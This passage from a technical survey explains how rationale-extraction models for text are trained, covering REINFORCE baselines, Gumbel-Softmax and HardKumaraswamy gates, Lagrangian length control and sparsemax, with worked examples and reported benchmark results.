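The costs in this example are far larger than real ones, but multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change the ratio of noise to gradient. Real costs also don't divide neatly into one part per word, and most words matter little. The growth with length agrees with *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, which gives a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of order $D^2$ for a cost that is a sum of $D$ terms. In the example, subtracting the mean makes the variance grow only in proportion to $D$. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, calls the variance of REINFORCE "prohibitive" for outputs of hundreds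 or thousands of tokens.

The 2016 model did learn despite this, after poor first passes through the smell reviews. One would expect a slow start from such noisy updates, but the predictor is also untrained at that point, and the two causes can't be separated from the curves alone. Recurrent selection made faster progress, perhaps because its choices are linked. If keeping "ruby" makes "red-amber" nearly certain, the two words amount to one coin toss instead of two, so there is less independent noise. Lei and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

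### Baselines and other ways to reduce the noise

The simplest practical baseline is a moving average of recent costs, for example $b \leftarrow 0.9\,b + 0.1\,\mathrm{cost}$ after every step. It decreases along with the costs as the model improves.

Mnih and Gregor (2014), in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks*, had already developed a fuller set of remedies for noisy gradients in networks with hidden yes-or-no variables. Many researchers then thought that such gradients were too noisy to train these networks, and Mnih and Gregor agreed that the plain estimate was unusable. They added a second baseline, which a small network computes from the input. In a rationale model, this baseline could account for an ambiguous review having a higher cost than a clear one under any mask. The network learns to minimise the squared difference between the cost and the baselines.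 As the one-word example at 0.8 shows, predicting the mean cost doesn't remove as much noise as possible, but Mnih and Gregor found that it worked as well as a theoretically optimal baseline.

They also divided the centred signal by a running estimate of its standard deviation, because its typical size can change dramatically during training and a fixed learning rate then fits badly. *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models* (2019) writes this rule as

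$$\frac{s - c}{\max(1, \sqrt{v})},$$

where $s$ is the raw signal and $c$ and $v$ are running averages of its mean and variance. The maximum in the denominator stops the rule from inflating small signals, so updates can die down when there is little left to learn.

Another remedy is to leave out the parts of the signal that a choice can't affect. When words are selected independently, the sparsity penalty for keeping "carbonation" doesn't depend on whether "ruby" is kept, so it can be left out of the update for "ruby" without changing the average update. But the prediction error can't be divided up like this, because it depends on all the selected words together. Baselines don't solve this problem either. *Variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives* (2016) describes a similar limit for an objective in which several samples share one signal. There, a baseline reduces the noise caused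 by the signal's size but not the noise caused by sharing it.

Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction only as a possible way to make training more stable. Guerreiro and Martins later added a moving-average baseline to their model, but it did not consistently improve accuracy or agreement between runs.

### Where the method is still in use

Rationale models for text have largely stopped using REINFORCE. Paranjape and colleagues tried it in 2020, found it "quite unstable", and switched to Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the random selection with a differentiable approximation. Dai and Goebel also use a version of Gumbel-Softmax, as do Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026) in *MIL-BERT*, a classifier that selects excerpts from documents of up to nearly a million tokens.

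REINFORCE and its descendants remain common where the predictor is an already trained language model that returns only an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes REINFORCE as "old, but it is not obsolete" and attributes the renewed interest to the training of language models, where a single score for a long answer again does not show which tokens were responsible for it. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a selector makes a weighted random choice to keep or drop each of several perspectives on a question, and a fixed language model reasons from those kept. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty proportional to the share of perspectives used. The update is plain REINFORCE without a baseline. The lack of a baseline is less of a problem when selecting from a short list of perspectives than from 145 words.

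*EffComp* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) trains a BERT-style network to select sentences from retrieved documents for a language model to use in answering a question. The selector draws several masks per question and compares each mask's reward with the group's average (GRPO). Because learning from one reward for many choices is slow, *EffComp* also stores the best mask found so far for each question and trains the selector to reproduce it directly. Training excludes questions that the language model gets wrong even with all the sentences, since these would teach the selector to keep everything, and questions that the language model gets right with no sentences, since these would teach the selector to keep nothing.

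On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the language model answered 37.4% of questions correctly when given about one twenty-seventh of the retrieved text, compared with 34.6% when given all of it. This gain can't all be attributed to REINFORCE-style training, because the selector had first learned to pick sentences that contain the answer.

*LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection* (Rammohan, Yassin and colleagues, 2026) is the recent work closest to the 2016 design, and works on images. It jointly trains a selector and a predicting network, with a separate keep-or-drop choice for each image patch. It uses the same group comparison as EffComp and clips extreme values. The predicting network first trains on complete images, so that its errors are informative when the selector starts to learn from them. The selector earns a reward for dropping patches only if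 the prediction is correct, which stops it from settling early on a degenerate selection. The choices are also linked, so that if the selector drops a region, it becomes more likely to drop the patches inside it.

One version classified 81.7% of ImageNet images correctly using about 10% of the patches, compared with 88.0% using all the patches. So joint training by sampling can work with well over a thousand choices per input. However, the selected patches are not a rationale in the strict sense, because the predicting network also receives a low-resolution summary of the whole image.

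## Gumbel-Softmax and HardKumaraswamy gates

REINFORCE does not use the gradient that a differentiable predictor could supply for each word. Reparameterization makes that gradient usable by writing a random draw as a differentiable function of the generator's parameters and noise that does not depend on them. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) explains this with the normal distribution. To draw a number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, a program can draw $\epsilon$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and compute $\mu + s\epsilon$. The result has the right distribution, and if $\mu$ rises by 0.01 while $\epsilon$ stays fixed, the result also rises by 0.01.

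For a mask, let $z = g_\theta(\epsilon)$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has a fixed distribution. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}[\mathrm{cost}(z)] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[\mathrm{cost}(g_\theta(\epsilon))] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla_z\, \mathrm{cost}(z)\; \nabla_\theta\, g_\theta(\epsilon)\big].$$

The gradient can move inside the average because the noise no longer depends on $\theta$. The first factor on the right is the predictor's response to a small change in each mask value, and the second is the mask's response to a small change in the generator.

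This fails for a yes-or-no choice. A program can keep "ruby" with probability 0.6 by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeping the word if $u > 0.4$. But this is a hard threshold again, so the second factor is zero for almost every draw. The two gates below replace the jump at the threshold with a ramp.

### The binary Gumbel-Softmax gate

Maddison and colleagues and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed the first gate independently. Its standard form for a word with logit $a$ is

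$$z = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right), \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1).$$

The term $\log u - \log(1-u)$ is logistic noise. Its sum with $a$ is positive with probability $\sigma(a)$, so keeping the word whenever the sum is positive would reproduce the original coin toss. The gate instead passes the sum through a logistic function whose steepness is set by the temperature $\tau$. Some papers, including Dai and Goebel's, write the gate as a softmax over two scores, "keep" and "drop", each with its own Gumbel noise. The two forms are equivalent because the difference between two Gumbel draws is logistic.

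If the generator gives "ruby" a probability of 0.6, the logit is 0.405 and three draws of $u$ give these values:

| Draw $u$ | Gate at $\tau = 1$ | Gate at $\tau = 0.5$ | Gate at $\tau = 0.1$ | Hard choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.391 | 0.292 | 0.012 | Hide |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.983 | Keep |
| 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.973 | 1.000 | Keep |

A low temperature brings the gate close to the hard choice but makes the gradient noisier. The derivative of the gate with respect to the logit is $z(1-z)/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$, this derivative is close to zero for most draws and reaches 2.5 for the few near the threshold.

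The one-word example used for REINFORCE illustrates the trade-off. The cost was 0.1 with "ruby" kept and 0.5 with it hidden, the probability of keeping it was 0.5, and the true gradient was −0.1. If the cost changes linearly between the two values, every draw gives a negative estimate, so no step pushes "ruby" in the wrong direction. At $\tau = 1$ the estimates are steady but biased, averaging −0.067 with a standard deviation of 0.03. At $\tau = 0.1$ they average −0.099, nearly the true value, but the standard deviation is 0.24.

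The advantage over REINFORCE grows with the length of the text. With 145 such words whose losses add up, the standard deviation of the estimate for "ruby" stays at 0.03 when $\tau = 1$, because the other words do not affect the slope for "ruby". REINFORCE had a standard deviation of 1.2 in that example, even with a baseline. A real predictor combines words, so their effects are less separate in practice.

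Jang and colleagues tested Gumbel-Softmax on networks that predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half through 400 binary variables. The loss was 58.5, compared with 72.0 for REINFORCE. Maddison and colleagues compared their version of the method with Mnih and Gregor's improved REINFORCE on models that generate digits, with mixed results. With two layers of binary variables, their method had a higher loss when the connections were linear (102.1 against 92.9) and a slightly lower one when they were nonlinear (87.9 against 88.4).

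### Soft masks in training, hard masks in use

The Gumbel-Softmax gate is never exactly 0 or 1, so during training the predictor receives some information from every word in the review. A user, however, needs a definite list of selected words. Rounding the gates at 0.5 gives that list, but the predictor then receives a kind of input it never trained on. For example, a word with a gate of 0.29 is partly visible to the predictor during training but is removed by rounding.

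The two networks may come to rely on the in-between values. A gate that can settle on 0.3 for one kind of word and 0.4 for another can pass on more information than a yes or no, and rounding destroys that extra information. Maddison and colleagues observed this on the digit-completion task, where the rounded network did much worse than the soft one at high temperatures. They also proved that the distribution of the binary gate has no peak between 0 and 1 when $\tau \le 1$. In their experiments, a temperature of 2/3 worked best for the sampled gates. Paranjape and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.7 for their sentence selector.

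Paranjape and colleagues print a formula that replaces the logit in the standard version with the log-probability, and the logistic noise with a single Gumbel draw. Under this formula, a sentence with probability $p$ gets a gate above 0.5 with probability $1 - e^{-p}$, which is only 63% when $p = 1$. The error may do little harm, since at inference their model ranks the sentences by $p$ and keeps the top ones.

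Another remedy is the straight-through version, which Jang and colleagues also describe. The predictor receives the rounded mask, and the backward pass uses the gradient of the soft gate. Dai and Goebel train their rationale models this way and lower the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training. At 5, the soft values cluster around 0.5, but the predictor receives only the rounded ones. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) describes both versions for selecting tiles from pathology slides, and uses the straight-through one to keep the number of selected tiles the same in training and evaluation.

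The drawback of the straight-through version is that its gradient combines the predictor's slope at one mask with the gate's slope at another. Maddison and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that straight-through gradients are the gradients of any loss. Jang and colleagues rounded the soft version's values at evaluation, and it still did better than the straight-through version, scoring 58.5 against 59.3 on digit completion and 105.0 against 111.5 on a model that generates digits (lower is better). In those tests, the mismatch between training and use therefore hurt results less than the straight-through approximation did.

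### The HardKumaraswamy gate

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, wanted to switch off parts of a network during training, which the Gumbel-Softmax gate cannot do completely. They stretched the gate's range slightly beyond 0 and 1 and clipped whatever fell outside, which produces exact zeros without losing the gradient. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov applied the same steps to the Kumaraswamy distribution and called the result HardKuma.

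The starting point is the Kumaraswamy distribution on the interval between 0 and 1, which has two positive shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. (This $a$ is not the logit from before.) It resembles the better-known Beta distribution, but has a simple formula for the probability that a draw is at most $k$:

$$F(k) = 1 - (1 - k^a)^b.$$

Setting $F(k) = u$ and solving for $k$ gives the inverse, which turns a uniform draw into a Kumaraswamy draw:

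$$k = \big(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}.$$

The remaining two steps stretch the draw to an interval from $l < 0$ to $r > 1$ and clip it:

$$t = l + (r - l)\,k, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, t)).$$

The generator outputs $a$ and $b$ for every word, while $l$ and $r$ are fixed settings. With $a = b = 0.5$ and a range from −0.1 to 1.1, three uniform draws give:

| Draw $u$ | Kumaraswamy value $k$ | Stretched value $t$ | Gate $z$ |
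|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

The gate is 0 whenever $k$ is at most $0.1/1.2$, and 1 whenever $k$ is at least $1.1/1.2$. The formula for $F$ therefore gives the exact probabilities:

$$P(z = 0) = F(0.0833) \approx 0.157, \qquad P(z = 1) = 1 - F(0.9167) \approx 0.206.$$

The other 64% of draws fall strictly between 0 and 1. The generator can shift these shares by changing the shape parameters:

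| $a$ | $b$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.7% | 63.7% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.0% | 23.8% | 62.2% |

Because $P(z = 0)$ has a formula, training can penalise the expected number of selected words rather than the number in a sample. Bastings and colleagues combine this penalty with a Lagrange multiplier to aim for a chosen selection rate.

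When $b$ is large, $(1-u)^{1/b}$ is close to 1, so computing the inverse loses digits when this term is subtracted from 1. Wasserman and Mateos (2024), in *Stabilizing the Kumaraswamy Distribution*, found instabilities in the inverse that affect PyTorch and TensorFlow, and proposed a fix. *LycheeDecode* (2026) uses HardKuma outside rationale extraction, in a method for making language models faster on long texts.

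### Where the gradient is zero

For a single draw, the chain rule splits the gradient for a shape parameter into four factors:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{cost}}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{cost}}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial t} \cdot \frac{\partial t}{\partial k} \cdot \frac{\partial k}{\partial a}.$$

The third factor is $r - l = 1.2$. The second comes from the clipping and is 1 when $t$ lies between 0 and 1, and 0 when $t$ lies outside. The draws of 0.1 and 0.9 therefore give no gradient from the prediction error, because a slightly different $a$ or $b$ would still leave the gate at 0 or 1. At $u = 0.5$, raising $a$ by 0.01 raises the gate by about 0.008, and raising $b$ by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.012. With these shape parameters, the 36% of draws that fall below 0.157 or above 0.794 give no such gradient.

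The clipping function has no derivative at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, where its slope changes abruptly. Training never needs the derivative at these points because a continuous draw hits either one with probability zero. The gate is also continuous there, so the loss changes gradually as a draw moves past either point, and the average of the sampled gradients is still the gradient of the average loss. With a hard threshold, the gate jumps, and the sampled gradients would all be zero even though the average loss changes.

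Louizos and colleagues do not expect the zero gradients to be a problem, since the widely used rectified linear units also have zero gradient for negative inputs. Each word gets a new draw every time its text is used in training, and some draws land on the ramp, where the gradient is not zero. Still, a word whose gate is almost always 0 rarely gets a gradient from the prediction error, so the generator may be slow to recover a useful word that it dropped early. The length penalty does not depend on the draw, so it keeps pushing the gate towards 0.

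### Words that are only partly hidden

A gate of 0.575, like any mask value between 0 and 1, scales the word's vector instead of hiding the word. The vector becomes shorter but keeps its direction, so the word is still identifiable in principle even at a gate of 0.05.

*Certified, Not Explained* (2026) applies the clipped gate of Louizos and colleagues to image patches. It counts a patch as closed only if its gate is exactly 0, and as open otherwise, even if the gate is only partly open.

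At test time, Bastings and colleagues remove the randomness by choosing the most probable of three outcomes for each word's gate (0, 1 or in between). If "in between" is the most probable, they set the gate to the mean of the underlying Kumaraswamy distribution. For $a = b = 0.5$ that mean is 0.533, so "ruby" would reach the predictor at about half strength. The rationale consists of all words with a gate above 0, so a plain highlight would make a word at half strength look the same as one at full strength.

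### Rationale quality on beer reviews

Bastings and colleagues compared HardKuma with their own reimplementation of the 2016 model, which uses REINFORCE. Both models select words recurrently and use the same kind of layers.

| Precision | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE version | 94.8% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| HardKuma | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| Selection rate, both models | 13% | 7% | 7% |

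The gain is largest on palate, where the older model had the most room to improve. However, the models differed in their length penalties as well as their gates. The HardKuma model adjusted its penalty automatically to reach the target rate, while the REINFORCE version used fixed penalty weights. Bastings and colleagues also tried automatic adjustment with REINFORCE, but training became unstable and sometimes selected every word. The comparison is therefore between two complete training methods, and it includes no measure of spread over repeated runs. Guerreiro and Martins describe models with sampled masks, including HardKuma, as sensitive to their settings, and later reruns of HardKuma are disputed.

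Paranjape and colleagues' comparison comes closer to isolating the gate's effect, since both versions use reparameterization. They replaced Gumbel-Softmax with Kumaraswamy gates under two ways of controlling length: a penalty for exceeding a set length and an information bottleneck. Overlap F1 counts a selected passage as correct if it overlaps enough with a human highlight. The scores are from the development sets.

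| Dataset and length control | Label F1, Gumbel-Softmax | Label F1, Kumaraswamy | Overlap F1, Gumbel-Softmax | Overlap F1, Kumaraswamy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, penalty | 79.4 | 81.8 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Movies, bottleneck | 81.5 | 83.4 | 21.8 | 21.5 |
| FEVER, penalty | 83.3 | 84.9 | 44.9 | 43.0 |
| FEVER, bottleneck | 84.7 | 85.6 | 45.5 | 45.5 |

Kumaraswamy gates improved label prediction by 0.9 to 2.4 points in all four cases, but agreement with the human highlights rose clearly in only one case and fell in two. The choice of gate thus seems to matter more for label prediction than for which sentences the model selects.

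### Which words the model drops

SST, a collection of short film-review sentences, also has sentiment labels for individual words. Bastings and colleagues used these labels to check which words each model dropped when HardKuma kept 24% of the text and the REINFORCE version kept 25%. Most of the dropped words were neutral, and HardKuma dropped relatively more neutral words than the REINFORCE version did. HardKuma also classified the sentences more accurately at every selection rate they tried.

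They consider it plausible that neutral words are unimportant for the prediction. This fits a task that depends heavily on words like "dull" and "moving". However, each word's label reflects that word alone, and a neutral word such as "but" can change which half of a sentence matters for the prediction.

### Gates on the links between two sentences

Bastings and colleagues also tried HardKuma on SNLI, where the task, as in E-SNLI, is to decide how a premise sentence relates to a hypothesis sentence. Choosing words from each sentence separately makes little sense here because what matters in one depends on the other, so they put the gates on the links between premise words and hypothesis words.

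The Decomposable Attention model computes a weight for every pair of a premise word and a hypothesis word, then normalises the weights with softmax, so every pair gets some weight. The HardKuma version replaces each weight with a HardKuma gate, which needs no normalisation. A ten-word premise and an eight-word hypothesis have 80 gates.

With a target of 10%, the trained model left 8.5% of the gates above 0, or about seven links in a pair of that size. Removing the other links lowered test accuracy from 86.5%, in their version of the original model, to 85.5%.

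## Keeping the rationale to a chosen length

A penalty weight sets how much each selected word adds to the loss, but the number of words the model keeps also depends on how much each one helps the prediction. Anyone who wants rationales of 13% of the text therefore has to guess a weight, train the model, measure the selection rate and try again. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which a network was meant to keep half of its parameters. They started from two penalty weights, one that left 25% and another that left 85%, and needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of 50%.

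The selection rate may also respond unevenly to the penalty weight. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, applied Louizos and colleagues' clipped gates to groups of parameters in an image classifier. The network kept more than 80% of its gates while the weight grew by several orders of magnitude, then suddenly dropped to less than 40%.

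A small example shows how such a jump can arise. Suppose the best rationale at each of three lengths gives the prediction loss below, and the penalty is the weight times the share of words kept.

| Share kept | Prediction loss | Total at weight 0.07 | Total at weight 0.08 | Total at weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.030 | 0.0335 | 0.0340 | 0.0350 |
| 13% | 0.026 | 0.0351 | 0.0364 | 0.0390 |
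| 30% | 0.010 | 0.0310 | 0.0340 | 0.0400 |

The model does best with 30% of the text when the weight on the length penalty is below 0.08, and with 5% when it is above. No weight makes 13% the best choice, because the first words added beyond 5% help little and the later ones help a lot. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a one-variable problem in which every fixed weight gives a solution that either breaks the limit or stays further within it than necessary.

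### A penalty that starts at a limit

Jain and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty so that it applies only above a chosen share $d$ of the text. For a mask with $|z|$ selected words out of $n$, the two penalties together are

$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|z|}{n} - d\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_t \frac{|z_t - z_{t-1}|}{n-1}.$$

With $d = 0.20$, up to 29 words of a 145-word review can be kept without a length penalty. Keeping 10 words or all 29 gives the same penalty apart from the contiguity term, so dropping useful words to get further below the limit has no benefit. Keeping 58 words, or 40%, adds a length penalty of $0.2\lambda_1$.

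The limit is soft because a model still exceeds it whenever the extra words lower the prediction error by more than they raise the penalty. So $\lambda_1$ still needs tuning. Jain and colleagues tried 20 combinations of the two weights per search, with $\lambda_1$ between 0.01 and 1 and $\lambda_2$ between 0 and 2, and had to search again when they wanted a different length. Many runs ended with either the whole document or nothing selected. The formula allows both outcomes because an empty mask has no penalty and a full mask, which has no switches, is penalized only for its length.

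### The expected length under HardKuma gates

The method in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* adjusts the penalty weight during training until the expected selection rate matches a target. With the Kumaraswamy formula $F$ and the stretched range from $l$ to $r$, the probability that the model selects word $t$ is

$$q_t = 1 - P(z_t = 0) = 1 - F\!\left(\frac{-l}{r-l};\ a_t, b_t\right).$$

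If the gates are independent given the text, the expected number of selected words and the expected number of switches are

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} q_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \big[\, q_t(1-q_{t+1}) + (1-q_t)\,q_{t+1} \big].$$

Suppose the first two of the three words "ruby red-amber and" have shape parameters $a = b = 0.5$, which give $q = 0.843$, and "and" has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 5$, which give $q = 0.182$. The expected number of selected words is $0.843 + 0.843 + 0.182 = 1.87$. The expected number of switches is 0.26 between the first two words and 0.72 between the last two, or 0.98 in total. Both totals vary smoothly with the shape parameters, so both have exact gradients, with no sampling noise.

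The beer models select words recurrently, so the gates are not independent. For these models, Bastings and colleagues compute each $q_t$ from the gates sampled so far, which makes the total an estimate that varies from sample to sample.

### Adjusting the weight during training

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the average prediction loss, $R(\theta)$ the expected share of selected words and $\rho$ the target share. The training problem is

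$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda\,\big(R(\theta) - \rho\big).$$

The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner minimisation is ordinary training with a length penalty. The outer maximisation enforces the target because the objective stays finite only at $R = \rho$. If the model kept more than $\rho$, raising $\lambda$ would increase the objective without limit, and if it kept less, lowering $\lambda$ would do the same.

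In practice, training alternates between the two:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(R - \rho), \qquad (\theta, \phi) \leftarrow (\theta, \phi) - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta,\phi}\big[\mathcal{L} + \lambda R\big].$$

The multiplier rises while the model keeps too much text and falls when it keeps too little. Suppose the target is 0.13, the step size $\eta_\lambda$ is 0.1 and the multiplier stands at 0.050. If the model currently keeps 30% of the text, the multiplier rises by $0.1 \times (0.30 - 0.13) = 0.017$. Further steps might look like this:

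| Share kept | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.017 | 0.067 |
| 0.25 | +0.012 | 0.079 |
| 0.13 | 0 | 0.079 |
| 0.10 | −0.003 | 0.076 |

In a review of 145 words, each word is $1/145$ of the text, so a multiplier of 0.067 adds a penalty of about 0.00046 per word. That is slightly above the range of 0.0002 to 0.0004 that Lei and colleagues tried by hand.

Bastings and colleagues give the objective but not the formula for updating the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues describe the additive rule above. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) uses a multiplicative rule for generative image models, $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda \exp(\eta_\lambda \bar{C})$, where $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of the violation over recent batches. With the same numbers and an average violation of 0.17, the multiplier rises only from 0.050 to 0.0509. The multiplier also stays positive,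 so it can discourage selection but never reward it.

Both rules can overshoot because the multiplier accumulates past violations. In the table, the multiplier is still 0.079 when the model reaches 13%, and if that is more than it takes to hold the rate there, the rationale keeps shrinking. Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset the multiplier to zero as soon as the model is within its limit. This suits an upper limit, which is what they wanted, better than an exact target. *ConSA* (2026) and *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which present methods for making language models smaller or faster, add a squared term, $\mu(R - \rho)^2$. Its slope shrinks to zero as the rate approaches the target, so it steadies training without accumulating past violations.

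A multiplier does not automatically make unreachable lengths reachable either. In the example with three lengths, the multiplier could oscillate around 0.08 while the rationale length jumped between 5% and 30%. Ramirez and colleagues reached the target on their one-variable problem with a more elaborate update that damps such swings.

On beer reviews, the HardKuma models kept exactly the shares of text that Bastings and colleagues targeted. Only the selection rate had a target, and they still chose the weight of the contiguity penalty from four values. The target applies to the average over all texts, so a model may keep 5% of one review and 21% of another. This is reasonable if the second contains more evidence, but a user can't count on any particular rationale being short.

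The user can also choose a tolerable loss instead of a length. To explain an already trained model, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) minimises the number of visible inputs under a limit on how much performance may suffer. The information bottleneck, by contrast, builds the desired selection rate into a prior.

### Where the control fails

Bastings and colleagues ran into instability when they combined the multiplier with plain yes-or-no gates. The length term is probably not the cause, because the expected number of words selected by independent yes-or-no choices is the sum of their probabilities, which is as exact as the HardKuma formula. Noise in REINFORCE's gradient estimates for the prediction error is a likelier cause, though they don't investigate it.

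The combination can work on an easier problem. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) searched a language model's 1,300 hidden units for the few that determine whether it produces a singular or plural verb. With REINFORCE and a limit on the number of units, the search took 3.6 hours, found 6 units and switched the verb's number in 87.6% of cases. With clipped gates, it took half an hour, found 4.3 units on average and switched the number in 92.3% of cases. The problem is easier because the search learns one mask for all sentences, whereas a generator has to produce a new one for every text.

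Early stopping, which ends training when the score on held-out data stops improving and keeps the best version so far, can also undermine length control. Guerreiro and Martins found that with HardKuma it often favoured models that selected almost all of the text. The multiplier takes time to rise, and until then the predictor receives nearly all of the text and scores well. The score may drop as the rationale shrinks, so the best-scoring version can be one from before the length control took effect. Guerreiro and Martins therefore trained HardKuma for the full 25 passes through the data. Bastings and colleagues chose their beer models by validation loss and still hit their targets, so the problem doesn't arise in every setup.

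Guerreiro and Martins found that HardKuma's average rationale length on beer reviews ranged from 0% to 17% of the text across five runs, even with full training and careful tuning.

The expected length can also differ from the length the user sees, because each HardKuma gate takes its most probable outcome at test time. Suppose all 145 words of a review have $a = 0.5$ and $b = 5$. Each word is selected with probability 0.182, so the expected rationale has 26 words. But the most probable outcome for every word is 0, so the rationale at test time is empty. The two lengths match only if training makes most gates almost certain to select or reject their words. *ConSA* relies on this. Huang and colleagues drop random gates altogether because the mismatch can make the final length unstable and hurt performance.

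### Cutting the rationale at test time

A cruder solution is to ignore how many words the model would select and cut every rationale to the same share of the text after training. The top-$k$ rule keeps the $k$ words with the highest scores from the generator. The contiguous rule keeps the unbroken span of $k$ words with the highest total score. Take $k = 3$ and these scores:

| ruby | colour | but | the | head | is | disappointing |
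|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Top-$k$ selects "ruby", "colour" and "disappointing". The best span, "ruby colour but", has a total of 1.8 and leaves out the reviewer's verdict.

Jain and colleagues used both rules because their REINFORCE and HardKuma models tended to select everything or nothing. They set $k$ to the average length of the human highlights, rounded to the nearest 10%, or to 20% where a dataset had none. Guerreiro and Martins did the same for their REINFORCE models, with lengths of 10 to 20%. The macro F1 scores of the REINFORCE models show how much depends on the rule:

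| Dataset | Experiment | Top-$k$ | Contiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Jain and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| AgNews | Jain and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Movies | Jain and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MultiRC | Jain and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| SST | Guerreiro and Martins | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| AgNews | Guerreiro and Martins | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| IMDB | Guerreiro and Martins | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Hotels | Guerreiro and Martins | 0.66 | 0.62 |

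Top-$k$ scores higher than the contiguous rule in all but one case, with a lead of 19 points on IMDB. The exception, in Jain and colleagues' experiments, was a set of medical trial abstracts, where the contiguous rule scored 0.53 and top-$k$ scored 0.47.

People find contiguous spans much easier to read than scattered words. Jain and colleagues had annotators rate the readability of the REINFORCE model's rationales from 1 to 5. Contiguous rationales scored 4.2 on Movies and 3.6 on MultiRC, while scattered ones scored 2.9 and 2.2. But on MultiRC, annotators judged only 57% of the answers correctly from the contiguous rationales, compared with 66% from the scattered words.

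Both rules can hurt accuracy because they give the predictor a kind of input it wasn't trained on. If the generator learned to keep everything, the predictor trained on full texts and now gets a fifth of each. The generator's scores don't help much in choosing that fifth, since its training never required it to rank the words. If the generator learned to keep nothing, the predictor trained on blanks and never learned to use words. A fixed $k$ also hurts a model that did learn sensible lengths. Such a model might keep two words of one review and forty of another, and a fixed $k$ adds irrelevant words to the first and cuts evidence from the second.

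HardKuma seems especially sensitive to this. Guerreiro and Martins report that it did poorly with both rules, and that using each gate's most probable outcome was critical to good results. On SST, their HardKuma models scored 0.80. Jain and colleagues' models scored 0.59 with top-$k$ and 0.60 with the contiguous rule, even though they used BERT and Guerreiro and Martins used a smaller LSTM. The test rule can't explain the whole gap, because Jain and colleagues also kept the original multiplier settings and picked the version with the best score on held-out data, a practice that Guerreiro and Martins found favours models that keep nearly all the text. A hard word budget avoids the mismatch in length by applying the same limit in training and in use.

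## Selecting words without randomness

The sampling methods draw random masks in training and use a fixed rule at test time. Sparsemax is deterministic at both stages. It turns the generator's scores into weights, often with many exact zeros, and has an exact gradient. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced it as a replacement for softmax.

### From scores to weights

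Softmax gives each word a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. An exponential is never zero, so every word keeps some weight. Sparsemax starts from the set $\Delta$ of probability vectors, which are lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and picks the one closest to the scores $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - s \rVert^2.$$

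For three words, $\Delta$ is a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one word, and each edge gives one word a weight of zero. The scores usually lie outside the triangle, and the closest point in the triangle is then often on an edge or at a corner.

The solution subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$p_i = \max(0,\ s_i - \tau), \qquad \tau = \frac{\big(\sum_{j \in S} s_j\big) - 1}{|S|},$$

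where $S$ is the set of words that keep a positive weight. To find $S$, the algorithm sorts the scores from highest to lowest as $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ and looks for the largest $k$ with

$$1 + k\,s_{(k)} > \sum_{j \le k} s_{(j)}.$$

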